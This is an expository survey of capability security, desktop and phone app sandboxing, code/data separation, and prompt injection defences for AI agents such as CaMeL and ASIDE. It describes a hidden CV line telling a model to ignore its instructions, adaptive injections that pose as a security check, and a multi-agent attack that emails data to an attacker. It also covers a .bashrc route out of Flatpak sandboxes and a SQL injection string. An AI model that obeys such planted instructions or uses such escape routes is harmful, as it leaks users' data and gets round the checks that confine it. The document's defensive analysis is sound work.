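Capabilities in general have the same difficulty. The caller of `countWords` has to know that the function needs to read one file, and a person starting a large application may have little idea what it needs. One could object that capabilities only move the problem of writing a good permission list from an administrator to the caller.

Dan Wallach and three colleagues raised a related objection in a 1997 paper on Java. They argued that a program with a capability can share it with others, so every program that receives one must be trustworthy, and on the web there is no limit to how many programs that could be. Miller and colleagues reply that a program can pass a capability only to something it already has a reference to. If Alice gives Bob's code a capability but does not trust Ted's code, she can avoid giving Bob's code any way to reach Ted's. This limits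 how far a capability can spread, but a program that legitimately needs both a private file and a connection to a stranger's server can still send the file there.

Miller argues in his thesis that no single administrator could know the least authority each part of a large system needs, because that would require understanding what every part does. The caller is better placed to choose because it specifies the request. It already has to identify the file, so it can grant access in the same step, as a user does by picking a file in a dialog box.

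This works well when a request identifies everything the program needs, as it does for `countWords`. It works less well for an open-ended request, such as fixing a failing build, because the caller has to pass something broad, such as the whole project folder, or let the program ask for more authority as it works. Whoever judges those requests may know no more than the readers who clicked "Enable Content". Even a reference to the whole project folder, though, gives the program much less than the user's full authority.

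Some code must also hold a lot of authority so that it can hand out parts of it. CapDesk runs with all of its user's authority, and a flaw in it would expose all of it. The advantage is that people can concentrate on checking this code, although MetaMask's faulty function shows that they may still miss something.

### Why these languages stayed in niches

Programmers rely on existing libraries, most of which are written to open files by name or use other global authority. Joe-E, a restricted version of Java that follows the capability rules, works with Java's usual tools, but its designers did not expect much existing Java code to fit the restrictions. Miller hoped people would replace old components gradually and become safer with each replacement. An old component can run under limits imposed from outside, but it cannot divide its authority among its own parts until someone rewrites it,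 so early adopters have to do a lot of work for a partial benefit.

Passing references can also be tedious. If a function deep inside a program needs to write to a log, every function between it and the start of the program may have to accept a reference to the log and pass it on. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) calls traditional capability designs awkward for this reason. It uses the programming language Scala 3, whose compiler can track which capabilities a piece of code uses, so programmers can pass some of them without writing out every step.

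Not all security researchers were persuaded either. In *Notice of New Thread*, Miller (2003) told a mailing list that the USENIX Security conference had rejected "Capability Myths Demolished", and invited people to discuss "our failure to convince". One rejection is weak evidence, but the rejected paper quotes several researchers who believed that capability systems could not revoke access or confine programs.

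Separate processes and operating system sandboxes were probably a bigger obstacle, because they offered some of the same protection without requiring a new language. Object-capability languages are most useful when code from several strangers has to work closely together in one program and a mistake could be expensive. MetaMask is one example, and Agoric, which runs smart contracts (programs that manage digital assets according to agreed rules), is another.

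*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* proposes using capabilities for AI agents. The agent writes its actions as Scala code, and the compiler checks which capabilities the code uses. (CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection, uses the word "capabilities" for labels attached to data.) The experiments test whether language models can write code that passes these checks, and whether the checks prevent some kinds of unsafe behaviour. If models can write such code reliably, the tedium of passing references will matter less, because people will not have to write the code.

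## Confining whole applications: desktop sandboxing and the resistance to it

An object-capability language can divide authority only inside programs written in it. An operating system sandbox limits a whole program, whatever language its developer used. Phone makers sandboxed apps from early on, while many desktop programs still run with their user's full authority.

### Why phones had an easier start

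When Apple opened the iPhone's App Store in 2008, it had no older store apps to break, so developers wrote their apps to fit the sandbox. The App Store was also the only official source of iPhone apps, so developers who disliked the rules had nowhere else to sell them. *Sandboxing on macOS* notes that Apple still requires sandboxing for other companies' apps on its platforms other than the Mac. Android adapted an old mechanism by giving each app its own user number, so the kernel separates two apps much as it would separate two people.

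Desktop programs already shared files, started one another and read one another's settings. An import tool, an editor and an email program might each in turn open the same photograph by name from the same folder. A sandbox that blocked all this would have broken much of the software people owned. Developers could also offer an unconfined version on their own websites.

### The Mac App Store

Apple added a sandbox to the Mac in 2007 but used it mainly for its own system processes. In 2011 it introduced a simpler version for other developers, the App Sandbox, and announced that new apps in the Mac App Store would have to use it. MacRumors' *Apple Extends Deadline for Sandboxing of Mac App Store Apps* (2012) reported that Apple had moved the deadline from November 2011 to March 2012 and then to 1 June. Apps already in the store could stay, and their developers could still fix bugs without adopting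 the sandbox.

*State of the Sandbox* (Blochberger, Rieck and colleagues, 2019) describes how Apple's sandbox works. Each app gets a private folder and at first cannot reach the user's other files, the microphone or the camera. Its developer requests more access by adding entitlements, of which Apple documents about 50. The developer's signature covers the list of entitlements, so nobody can alter it unnoticed. Apple's reviewers also read the list and may ask why an app needs a particular entitlement.

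An image editor would probably have the entitlement to read and write files the user selects, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *the app sandbox* (2023). This entitlement depends on a powerbox, a trusted file dialog that runs outside the app. When the user clicks "Open", the app requests the dialog from the system. The dialog can display all the user's files without revealing them to the app. Picking a file grants permission, so the system lets the app open that file without a separate prompt.

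Some developers could not make their programs comply with these rules. In February 2012, Atlassian announced in *Between a rock and a hard place* that it would stop updating SourceTree, a tool for managing versions of source code, through the store. It said the sandbox would force it to remove features and make the program harder to use, so it offered new versions free on its own website instead.

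Panic, the maker of the web development editor Coda, tried for longer. Engadget's *Panic announces upcoming Coda 2.5 will not be available in Mac App* (2014) reports that Panic worked with Apple and overcame most of the difficulties, but the company released version 2.5 outside the Mac App Store, without a sandbox, rather than delay it further. Panic's *Introducing Coda 2.5* says "wrestling with sandboxing" had already been a major cause of delay. MacSurfer reported that the makers of Alfred, a search and shortcut tool, kept a version in the store but told users who wanted the big new features to download it from their website.

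### How many Mac apps use the sandbox?

Blochberger and colleagues collected free apps from the Mac App Store and apps from MacUpdate, a website that doesn't require sandboxing. They launched each app and used the operating system to check whether it was running in a sandbox. Pastukhova, Synytsia and Stulova repeated the study about five years later in *R+R* and added open-source apps.

| Source of apps | 2019 study | 2024 study |
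|---|---|---|
| Mac App Store | 93.5% of 8,366 | 99.1% of 4,314 |
| MacUpdate | 10.9% of 4,672 | 26.1% of 564 |
| Open-source collections | Not included | 17.8% of 1,757 |

In 2019, almost all the store apps without a sandbox dated from before the rule. The researchers found 173 apps both in the store and on MacUpdate. Of these, 94 used the sandbox only in the store version, 53 used it in both and 26 in neither. Some MacUpdate copies may have been older or had extra features, but the comparison is still strong evidence that developers sandboxed these apps more because of Apple's rule than by preference.

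The increase at MacUpdate is less certain. Pastukhova and colleagues, who work for the Mac software company MacPaw, selected 2,239 apps from the site but got usable results for only 564, because they could not run many of the apps or determine their sandbox status.

The permissions were fairly narrow. Among sandboxed apps in the 2019 study, 66% could make network connections and 45% could read and write files the user selected, but only about 5% could read and write the whole Downloads folder. The researchers looked closely at the apps with the most entitlements and found nothing suspicious, though they did not test whether apps used every entitlement they requested. Updates added more than twice as many entitlements as they removed.

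An app can still have more authority than its entitlements show. Many Mac apps come with helper programs that have entitlements of their own. The researchers compared 110 apps from MacUpdate with their helpers, and in 95 cases at least one helper had more privileges than the main app, usually because the helper had no sandbox. Six store apps also ran without a sandbox even though they requested one, because an invisible character sequence at the start of their entitlement lists kept the system code from starting it. Until Apple fixed this flaw, any developer could have used it to get around Apple's rule.

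### Store apps and ordinary programs on Windows

When Microsoft released Windows 8 in 2012, it put apps from its new store in the AppContainer sandbox. Each app had a manifest file that listed permissions, such as using the internet, the webcam or the user's pictures folder. For other files, the app used a system file picker that worked as a powerbox. Existing desktop programs kept working because they stayed outside the sandbox. A developer could not confine one just by writing a manifest, because the new apps had to use a different programming library. Many developers had little reason to rewrite a program that still worked.

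From 2016, Microsoft let developers package ordinary desktop programs for the store. These programs usually declare a permission called `runFullTrust`, which lets them run with the user's authority, so a program's presence in the store no longer shows that Windows confines it. In 2023 Microsoft released a preview of Win32 app isolation, an optional way for developers to run ordinary programs in AppContainer. It includes a tool that records what a program tries to access, which helps the developer list the permissions the program needs.

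### Flatpak and Snap

Programs from a Linux distribution's own repositories traditionally run without a sandbox. Flatpak and Snap, which are newer ways of distributing Linux applications, use a manifest to state what a program may access. Flatpak's permissions can name individual folders. Snap has a list of permissions such as `camera` and `home`, and `home` excludes hidden files, where programs often keep their settings.

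*A Study of Application Sandbox Policies in Linux* (Dunlap, Enck and Reaves, 2022) compared 283 applications that were available in both formats in September 2020. About 42% of the Flatpak versions had enough access to escape their sandbox, in most cases because they could write to the user's whole home folder. Such a program could add a command to `.bashrc`, a file that Bash reads when it starts. The next time the user opened a terminal, Bash would run the command outside the sandbox.

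Snap versions could not do this, but about 10% of them used "classic" mode, which has no sandbox and requires approval from the store. The Snap version of Visual Studio Code uses this mode.

The people who write the manifests do seem to try to limit permissions. Over ten months, about 30% of the applications changed their permissions, and around 90% of the permissions added were narrow. The packager of the messaging program Signal, for example, replaced access to the whole home folder with access to particular folders inside it.

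They still made many mistakes. About three-quarters of the applications had different kinds of access in the two formats, so Dunlap and colleagues tested those whose file or network access differed. Seventeen versions lacked file access they needed, and 15 had file access they did not need. For network access, the counts were 9 and 42. A simple fire-fighting game, for instance, could read the user's home folder but worked as well without that access. These counts leave out any mistake that both versions of an application shared.

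Flatpak's version of the password manager NordPass had the opposite problem. It could import passwords from a file, but its file dialog showed only files inside the sandbox, so users had to move the file there first. Linux has a powerbox for such cases, called a portal, and Flatpak's *Sandbox Permissions* recommends portals over broad access to files. But the application's code has to call the portal, and the person who packages an application is often not its developer and cannot add that call. Broad file access may then be the only way to keep the application working.

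### Programs that confine themselves

Developers can also write restrictions into their own programs. On OpenBSD, a security-focused version of Unix, a program can call `pledge` to give up whole categories of operation and `unveil` to limit the folders it can see. Linux's Seccomp, which is more complicated, filters the requests a program makes to the kernel. FreeBSD's Capsicum can largely limit a program to the files and connections it already has open.

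*Sandboxing Adoption in Open Source Ecosystems* (Alhindi and Hallett, 2024) searched the source code of software packages for four operating systems in 2023. The share of packages that used sandboxing mechanisms directly was 0.14% on FreeBSD, 0.62% on Fedora, 0.68% on Debian and 1.48% on OpenBSD. Many more packages depended on a package that used them, but this may protect only a small part of what the dependent packages do. The search covered mainly C and C++ code and counted packages rather than separate programs. Of the 406 Debian packages that used sandboxing directly, 97 were versions of Firefox.

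After a fresh installation of OpenBSD, 33 of the 36 running processes had restricted themselves, compared with 5 of 120 on Debian. OpenBSD's developers maintain both the sandbox and the programs that come with the system, so they can change them together. Most of those programs are also system services with fairly fixed needs.

The ability to run scripts made gmid, a small web-like file server, harder to sandbox. Seccomp and Capsicum apply a program's limits to anything it starts, so a script that needed more access than the server could fail. The developer therefore split gmid into two processes and confined only the one that listened for visitors, leaving the one that ran scripts unconfined. On OpenBSD, scripts did not inherit the limits, so the developer could restrict both processes, but the scripts themselves still ran unconfined.

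### Why developers resisted

The most serious objection was that the sandbox made some features impossible. A developer can usually rewrite code that opens a file in a way the sandbox blocks, but if no entitlement covers what a feature needs, the developer has to remove it. *The Mac App Store's future of irrelevance* (2012) also points out that people had already bought some of these apps. These customers could lose a feature they had paid for, or have to get future versions elsewhere.

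Even when a program could work in a sandbox, converting it took time. The developer of gmid wrote 549 lines of code for Seccomp, 96 for `pledge` and `unveil`, and 28 for Capsicum. Experience does not seem to make Seccomp simple. *Playing in the Sandbox* (2025) asked seven developers who had used Seccomp before to confine the same program, and each produced a different solution. In 2012, an independent developer called Reece told MacStories that he still planned to remove his video app Clipstart from the Mac App Store because he wanted to spend his time on new features, even though Apple had postponed its sandboxing deadline.

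Mac developers had to accept the sandbox to sell through Apple's store, which had other drawbacks and attractions, so the number who left or stayed is a poor measure of what they thought of the sandbox itself. Apple took 30% of the price, and developers could not offer existing customers a discount on a major new version, which Panic also complained about. The makers of the email program Postbox may have left for several reasons. According to *The Mac App Store's future of irrelevance*, they had put up with the lack of paid upgrades until the sandbox required them to remove features. Other developers may have accepted the sandbox to get Apple's iCloud service, since only store apps could use it to synchronise data, as iClarified's *Mac App Store Sandbox Leaves Developers Frustrated* (2012) explains.

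The App Sandbox also made apps prompt users repeatedly for access to files that they could previously open without asking. The original version did not keep a user's file choices after an app closed, so the app had to ask again before reopening the same documents. *Sandbox Deadline* (2012) reports that Apple added security-scoped bookmarks to preserve these choices, but documented them only a few days before announcing the June deadline. With bookmarks, apps could ask just once for each file or folder.

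Users had little reason to reward developers for sandboxing their apps. A sandboxed app looks like any other, and the Mac's Activity Monitor doesn't show which apps are sandboxed unless the user turns on a hidden column. Blochberger and colleagues found no sign that apps with fewer entitlements got better ratings. They suggest warning users about apps without a sandbox, though they doubt that such warnings work well.

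### Polaris

In the mid-2000s, researchers at Hewlett-Packard tried to confine ordinary Windows programs without help from the programs' developers. Their system for Windows XP, Polaris, had its first test users in June 2005 and a beta version a year later. It ran each program under a restricted account that could access little besides the program's own files, such as its fonts and libraries.

When a user double-clicked a spreadsheet, Polaris did the following:

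1. It copied the spreadsheet to a folder that the restricted account could use.
2. It started a separate process, with the user's own rights, to copy any changes back to the original.
3. It started Excel under the restricted account.

A macro virus in the spreadsheet could damage that file but not search the user's other documents or install itself in the startup folder. When the user clicked "Open" in Excel, Polaris replaced Excel's dialog with a powerbox and gave Excel access to the file the user picked.

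Most early users hardly noticed Polaris. One executive used it without trouble for several days before the team told him it was on his computer. Some users encountered viruses, but any damage they reported was limited to the restricted account. This evidence comes from Polaris's own developers and a trial with 25 people at Hewlett-Packard and some outsiders, so it shows the idea could work in daily use, but not how much it reduced infections.

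Polaris did not work with many games or with the encryption program PGP, and it had trouble with spreadsheets that referred to other spreadsheets. It also did not restrict network access, so a virus could send out the document the user had open. Users could always start a program normally, with all their authority. *Aligning usability and security* (2006), a separate usability study of the alpha version, reported that participants knowingly gave up some security to finish their work faster.

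### User-driven access control

A powerbox handles files, but programs also use cameras, locations and contacts. *User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) extended the idea to these with "access control gadgets", which are buttons that the system draws inside an app. Clicking a camera gadget in a chat program both takes a picture and gives the program permission to have it.

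This is safe only if the click is real and the user has seen the button. The system therefore prevents the app from drawing over a gadget or faking a click on it. A gadget also works only after it has been fully visible in the same place for at least 200 milliseconds, so an app cannot make one appear just as the user clicks. A malicious app could still get people to click, for example by using location buttons as the circles in a game of noughts and crosses.

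The researchers tried 100 popular Android apps and found 143 uses of sensitive resources, 62% of which directly followed something the user did. They concluded that 95 of the apps could work without full permanent access if the system also offered gadgets for scheduled tasks, such as updating a weather forecast, and could display some data for an app without giving the app that data. The other five had to respond to events such as an incoming text message, when there is no click to show what the user wants.

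Roesner and colleagues also examined 70 known flaws in Chrome and Firefox that involved access to users' data and devices, and judged that their design would have prevented 61. This was an assessment on paper, although they also built a working prototype. The design also matched what many people already expected. In a survey of 139 people, more than 40% wrongly believed that an app could read the clipboard only when the user pasted something, a belief that gadgets would make true.

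### An editor, a build tool and a shell

A powerbox suits a text editor because the user picks a file just before the editor needs it. Some jobs need more than one file, such as editing a web page whose pictures are in another folder, but the user can often solve this by choosing a folder that contains them all.

Suppose a programmer clicks "Build" instead. The build tool may read thousands of source files, start a compiler, run scripts that came with the project, download libraries and sign the finished program with a private key. The click identifies the job but not the resources it needs. If the programmer picks the project folder, the tool gets the source code, but the compiler, the libraries and the key are probably somewhere else. If the system asked about each one, the programmer would have to answer many questions about files they may never have heard of. Someone can put the project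 and its tools in one sandbox, as some coding agents do, but must decide what to include before the build starts.

Shell commands often name files, and typing `rm report.txt` chooses a file as clearly as clicking on it does. But the system cannot reliably tell which words in a command are file names, and a script may open files whose names nobody typed. Mac users can see the result in Terminal, where they type shell commands. macOS asks for consent before any app, even an unsandboxed one, can read certain private data, and it treats a request from a command in Terminal as a request from Terminal itself. If the user agrees, later commands get the same access, including those in a script the user has just downloaded.

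## Separating code from data: interpreters and language models

A downloaded script can use Terminal's permissions because the user had a shell run it. Attackers can often run commands without the user's help by finding a program that runs their data as commands. The usual defence is to keep code and data separate, so that outsiders can supply only data. This works very well for databases, but nobody has yet built a reliable version of it into a language model.

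### Code and data

Cohen pointed out that the same text can be data to one program and code to another. Text is code to a program if it determines which operations the program carries out, and data if the program only operates on it.

Programs mix the two up most easily when they build code by joining pieces of text. Suppose a shop's staff can search for orders by surname. The shop's website creates a query in SQL, the usual language for databases:

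```
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = '" + surname + "'"
```

If someone types `Jones`, the database returns the orders of everyone called Jones. If someone types `' OR '1'='1`, the database receives this:

```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = '' OR '1'='1'
```

The first quotation mark the attacker typed ends the surname, so the database treats the rest as part of the query. Since 1 always equals 1, the condition is true for every order, and the website displays them all. This attack is called SQL injection. The same mistake can cause errors without an attacker, because the apostrophe in O'Brien also ends the surname early.

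The programmer could add code to neutralise quotation marks, but would have to remember it in every query, much as the author of a shell script has to remember to quote every file name. A parameterised query is a better repair:

```
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = ?"
database.run(query, [surname])
```

The database first parses the query, which means working out its structure. This query takes rows from one table and compares one column with a missing value. The database fills in the surname only after parsing, so nothing in the surname can add a condition or a command. If someone types `' OR '1'='1`, the database returns only the orders of customers whose surname is exactly that text. The same is true whatever the surname contains, so the repair also works against attacks nobody has thought of yet.

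Programmers still have to use parameterised queries consistently. If another part of the website later inserts a stored surname directly into the text of a new query, the surname can become code again. The fix also spread slowly. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that people first described SQL injection in the 1990s but attacks peaked around 2010. They are now rare, after a decade of break-ins led to better defaults.

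### Memory and web pages

Processors have a similar problem because a program's instructions and its data are both numbers in memory. In a buffer overflow, an attacker sends a program more data than it has room for, and the surplus overwrites neighbouring memory. If that memory holds the address of the code to run next, the attacker can make the processor jump to the data they just sent and run it as code.

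Operating systems can now mark areas of memory as non-executable, and the processor will not run anything stored there. Attackers responded by stringing together fragments of code already in the program. The rule still works as intended during these attacks, because they add no code.

Web pages can also mix code with data. If a website copies a visitor's comment into a page without checking it, and the comment contains a script, other visitors' browsers will run the script with the website's authority. Content Security Policy lets the website send browsers a separate list of the scripts they may run. For example, the policy `script-src 'self'` allows only script files from the website's own origin, so the browser ignores a script inside a comment. It also ignores scripts that the site's programmers wrote directly into the page, so they have to move these into files or label them in a way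 an attacker cannot guess. Some sites turn off this part of the policy instead and lose much of the protection.

Defences like these limit who can give a program instructions, but not what the instructions can do. If the shop's website uses a database account that can delete every order, a bad query from the shop's own programmer can still delete them all. Separating code from data would not have stopped the Melissa virus either, because Word treated macros as code and was designed to run them.

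### One sequence of tokens

A language model receives text from several sources. The developer supplies standing instructions (the system prompt), the user makes a request, and the surrounding software adds material from files, emails or web pages. The software converts all of this into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and joins them into one sequence. The model predicts the next token from the whole sequence, adds it to the end and repeats.

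The software can put special tokens between the parts to mark who supplied each one, and can stop outsiders from forging them. But the model receives these tokens in the same sequence as everything else. It has no equivalent of the database's parser, which fixes the steps before the outsider's text arrives. Training makes a model more likely to follow the user than a web page, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

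Prompt injection exploits this. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview, and the model may do it.

Simon Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection because he saw that both result from joining trusted and untrusted text. David C thinks the comparison is dangerous because it leads people to expect a similar fix. A database handles instructions and data differently, so programmers can enforce the difference. Inside a model there is only ever a "next token", so prompt injection may never have a complete fix. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Tymshare could in principle have repaired its compiler by making it specify which authority it was using, but nobody knows how to make a model do this reliably.

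His advice is to assume that attackers will sometimes succeed, and to use ordinary software to limit the damage. He likes the rule that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. This resembles Java's stack inspection, which blocked a request to open a file if it originated with an untrusted applet. In Java, the restriction ended once the applet's routine had finished, but a stranger's email stays in the model's sequence and can affect everything the agent does afterwards. The agent would therefore have to keep its reduced privileges until someone cleared the sequence, which would also erase its useful work.

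*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* makes a similar point with a hypothetical no-execute rule that holds only with some probability. If a model resists an attack 99% of the time and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers can do better by changing the text after each failure.

A parameterised query guarantees that the database will not treat any input text as part of the command. Removing the randomness from a language model would not provide a similar guarantee. The model would give the same answer to the same text every time, but its developers still could not say in advance which texts would mislead it.

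### Teaching models to tell the difference

*Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to measure how well models do this. In the test, a model receives a task, some data and an unrelated question with an obvious one-word answer. In one example, the task was to judge whether a text was positive or negative, and the question was what to call a group of crows. The model should answer "murder" if the question is among the instructions, but treat the question as more text to judge if it is in the data.

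Their score is based only on questions the model answers when they are in the instructions. It is the percentage of those questions that the model does not answer when they are in the data. A model that answers 1,000 questions as instructions and 800 of those as data scores 20%.

Nine models scored between 13% and 73% on 9,160 such examples. Carefully worded prompts raised GPT-4's score from 21% to 95%, although GPT-4 had also helped write the test. Even then, it answered hundreds of questions in the data that it should not have answered. For the seven smaller models, extra training raised the average score from 37.5% to 95.5%, but they answered only 50% of the questions they were supposed to answer, down from 68%. These models are now old and the questions were harmless, so the scores are weak evidence of how well today's models would resist an attack.

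Developers also train models to rank instructions by source. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed an "instruction hierarchy", in which some kinds of input take priority over others and plain data comes last. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* calls the protection this gives "probabilistic at best".

A more ambitious approach changes the model's design. A model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and normally a word gets the same embedding whether it comes from the user or from a stranger's email. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the embeddings of data by 90 degrees. It takes the numbers in pairs and turns each pair (x, y) into (−y, x), so a word has one embedding as an instruction and another as data. The surrounding software selects which tokens to rotate, and an attacker's text cannot change that selection.

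They then gave models with and without the rotation the same ordinary training, with no examples of attacks. Depending on the model, the rotation raised the separation score by 12 to 44 percentage points. On four sets of prompt injection tests, the average success rates of attacks fell from 14.7% to 4.9%, 15.3% to 8.8%, 45.6% to 28.1% and 45% to 36%. The models were fairly small, and each test was a single exchange rather than a long task with tools.

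The rotation helped cause the improvement. When the researchers gave injected text the embeddings of instructions, the model followed it almost twice as often. A simple classifier could also distinguish instructions from data perfectly using the model's first layer. So the model had reliable information about which text was data, but it still followed some of the instructions in that text. A processor also has a reliable label for each area of memory, but its circuits enforce a fixed rule about that label, whereas a model has to learn how to treat text labeled as data.

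### Testing against attackers who adapt

Many defences looked much better when they were new, because researchers tested them with a fixed list of attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden answers. For most of these defences, the original studies had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated search, reinforcement learning and a competition with over 500 people, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

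One defence repeats the user's request after any untrusted text, so that the model does not lose track of it. Another marks which text the model should trust. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two defences, but attacks adapted to them succeeded over 95% of the time. One successful injection presented the attacker's task as a security check that the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the request did not help, because the check appeared to be part of carrying it out.

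Research in 2026 points the same way:

- **April.** *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an automated attacker that learned from its failures. Every defence that relied on the model eventually broke. Ordinary code that checked the model's replies for secrets let none through in 15,000 attacks. Secrets are probably easier for such code to recognise than harmful actions.
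- **June.** *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that some of the defences that did best against fixed attacks failed up to 50% of the time against adaptive ones.
- **October.** *RAISED* (2026) presented a new training method but claimed only that it resists fixed attacks. The researchers also tried an adaptive attack, but their attacking program mostly failed to get started, and they rightly did not count this as a success for the defence.
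- **November.** *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that models resisted less well as the attacking model became stronger, and concluded that prompt injection "is not solved".

Training can still make attacks rarer and harder to carry out, which is worthwhile. But a low attack success rate on a fixed test does not show that a model separates instructions from data, because an attacker can write an attack the test did not include.

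### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates code from data outside the model. It builds on Willison's earlier idea of having one model plan and use tools while another reads untrusted text. Willison explains the system in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025).

Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he wanted, and says that the details are in the meeting notes. CaMeL would handle the request roughly as follows:

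1. A planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs a fact from the notes, the interpreter passes them to a second model, which has no tools and can only return a value such as an email address. The planning model never sees this value.
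4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. Anything calculated from that value gets the same tags.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy. It then allows the call, refuses it or asks the user.

The program might look like this:

```
notes   = read_file("meeting-notes")
title   = ask_reader("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
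address = ask_reader("What is Bob's address?", notes)
send_email(to=address, attachment=read_file(title))
```

If someone adds a sentence to the notes telling the agent to delete the user's files, the agent won't delete them, because the program has no step that deletes files. Like a parameterised query, CaMeL fixes the steps before the outsider's text arrives, so the text can only supply values for those steps.

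An attacker could still fill a gap with a harmful value by listing their own address in the notes as Bob's. Willison's original idea did not prevent this. CaMeL's tags record that the address came from the notes, so a policy can stop the email or make the system ask the user first. False text can also affect which branch the interpreter takes if the program contains a choice, such as "if the meeting is on Friday, send a reminder", but the interpreter can take only branches that the planning model wrote.

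Because the plan is a short program, other software can also check it before it runs. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that tests whether a plan follows rules about the order of its steps, such as getting human approval before disconnecting a computer from the network. No checker can work for every program, but CaMeL's restricted language makes these plans much easier to analyse than ordinary scripts.

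### What CaMeL costs

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a collection of 97 ordinary tasks in areas such as banking and travel, with accompanying attacks. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, repeat CaMeL's published results for GPT-4o, in which no attacks succeeded but the agent completed only 53.6% of the ordinary tasks. They measured 83.0% for an agent without a defence. Debenedetti and colleagues found that a typical task used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens with CaMeL as without it.

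Other researchers' reruns gave similar or worse results. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5, and it completed 49 of the 97 tasks. Of the tasks it did not complete, the plan failed to do what the user had asked in 22 and broke a security rule in at least 17. *SecureClaw* (2026) adapted CaMeL to a different test setup, where none of 629 attacks succeeded but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 tasks.

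CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less when the models are better. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested five models on professional tasks in which several agents work together. Giving each agent its own copy of CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, CaMeL reduced the average success rate of attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so these fixed attacks cannot show how much protection CaMeL would add for the strongest models.

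Bhagwatkar and colleagues used a second model to remove suspicious instructions from everything the tools returned. With GPT-4o, this also stopped every attack on AgentDojo, and the agent completed 74% of the ordinary tasks. These results look better than CaMeL's, but the method works only if the second model recognises each attack, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues themselves consider AgentDojo's attacks weak. CaMeL is preferable because its protection against new steps does not depend on recognising attacks.

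The attacks that still succeeded in the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues all crossed from one agent to another. In one demonstration, a coordinating agent fetched a summary of job applicants from a database and sent it to another agent, with a request to forward it to a colleague. The database contained an injected instruction, which neither the coordinating agent nor the agent that read the database followed. But the receiving agent's planning model took in the whole message as its user's request, and added a step that emailed the data to the attacker. The same flaw exists if the shop's website joins a stored surname into a new query. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed the flaw in their agents by giving them separate channels for instructions and data, and no attacks succeeded after that.

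CaMeL also needs someone to write and maintain its security policies. When a policy requires the user's approval, the user may get tired of being asked and approve everything, as readers of Office documents did. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

### Instructions the agent needs to find

The main objection to CaMeL is that useful agents must sometimes follow instructions they find while working. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a failing build, and the project contains a guide with instructions to install a library and run a setup script first. A human programmer would follow the guide. CaMeL's planning model cannot include those steps, because it writes the plan before the agent opens the guide.

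The plan could include a step that extracts commands from the guide and another that runs them in a shell. But this treats text from the guide as code, so an attacker who altered the guide could make the shell run any command, even though the interpreter would still be following the plan exactly. A policy could block commands that come from untrusted text, but then the agent could not use the guide.

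Even long plans work poorly for tasks that depend on what the agent finds. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied the method to agents that operate a desktop. The planning model accounted for most of the cost because it had to write out in advance what to do in many possible situations. Willison's *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) quotes eleven researchers who openly accept this limit. Their designs protect agents by preventing them from "solving arbitrary tasks", which in effect gives up some of the generality that made it impossible to list an agent's privileges in advance.

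One reply is to judge an instruction by who wrote it. The user could designate the build guide as instructions for the agent, and the system would then treat it as code, much as someone does by running `install.sh`. This is reasonable if the user trusts everyone who can edit the guide. However, *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* warns that agents often have no good way to tell where an instruction came from.

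The same work also suggests considering how far an instruction changes the task. If a user asks for a summary of a bug report that depends on a second one, it makes sense to read both. An instruction to email the reports to a stranger has nothing to do with the request. People can usually recognise such differences, but a system that uses a model to judge them is again relying on the model's tendencies.

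A third reply is to let the agent follow the guide inside a sandbox, as browsers sandbox scripts that arrive while a page is running. Nobody then has to decide whether each instruction is legitimate. If the sandbox contains only the project and the tools for building it, a malicious guide cannot give the agent access to the programmer's email or bank account. It could still lead the agent to add harmful code to the project, which the programmer might later run outside the sandbox.

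## The authority AI agents are given in practice

Some coding agents start in a sandbox that lets them change little besides the project they are working on. Others can do everything their user can from the start. People call both arrangements the agent's "default permissions", a phrase with at least three meanings.

### What "default permissions" can mean

An AI agent's authority can mean three things. The first is what the agent's process could do if nothing stopped it. On a personal computer this is usually everything the user can do, because the process inherits the user's rights as a shell does. The second is which actions the agent asks about first. An agent that asks before every command may still have full user authority, so one careless "yes" could allow anything the user can do. The third is which actions something outside the model, usually the operating system, will block regardless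 of the command the model chooses.

OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes two separate controls for Codex, the company's coding agent. The sandbox limits which files and network connections Codex's commands can use, and the approval policy determines when Codex must ask to exceed those limits. Programs that Codex starts, such as a test runner, inherit the sandbox's limits.

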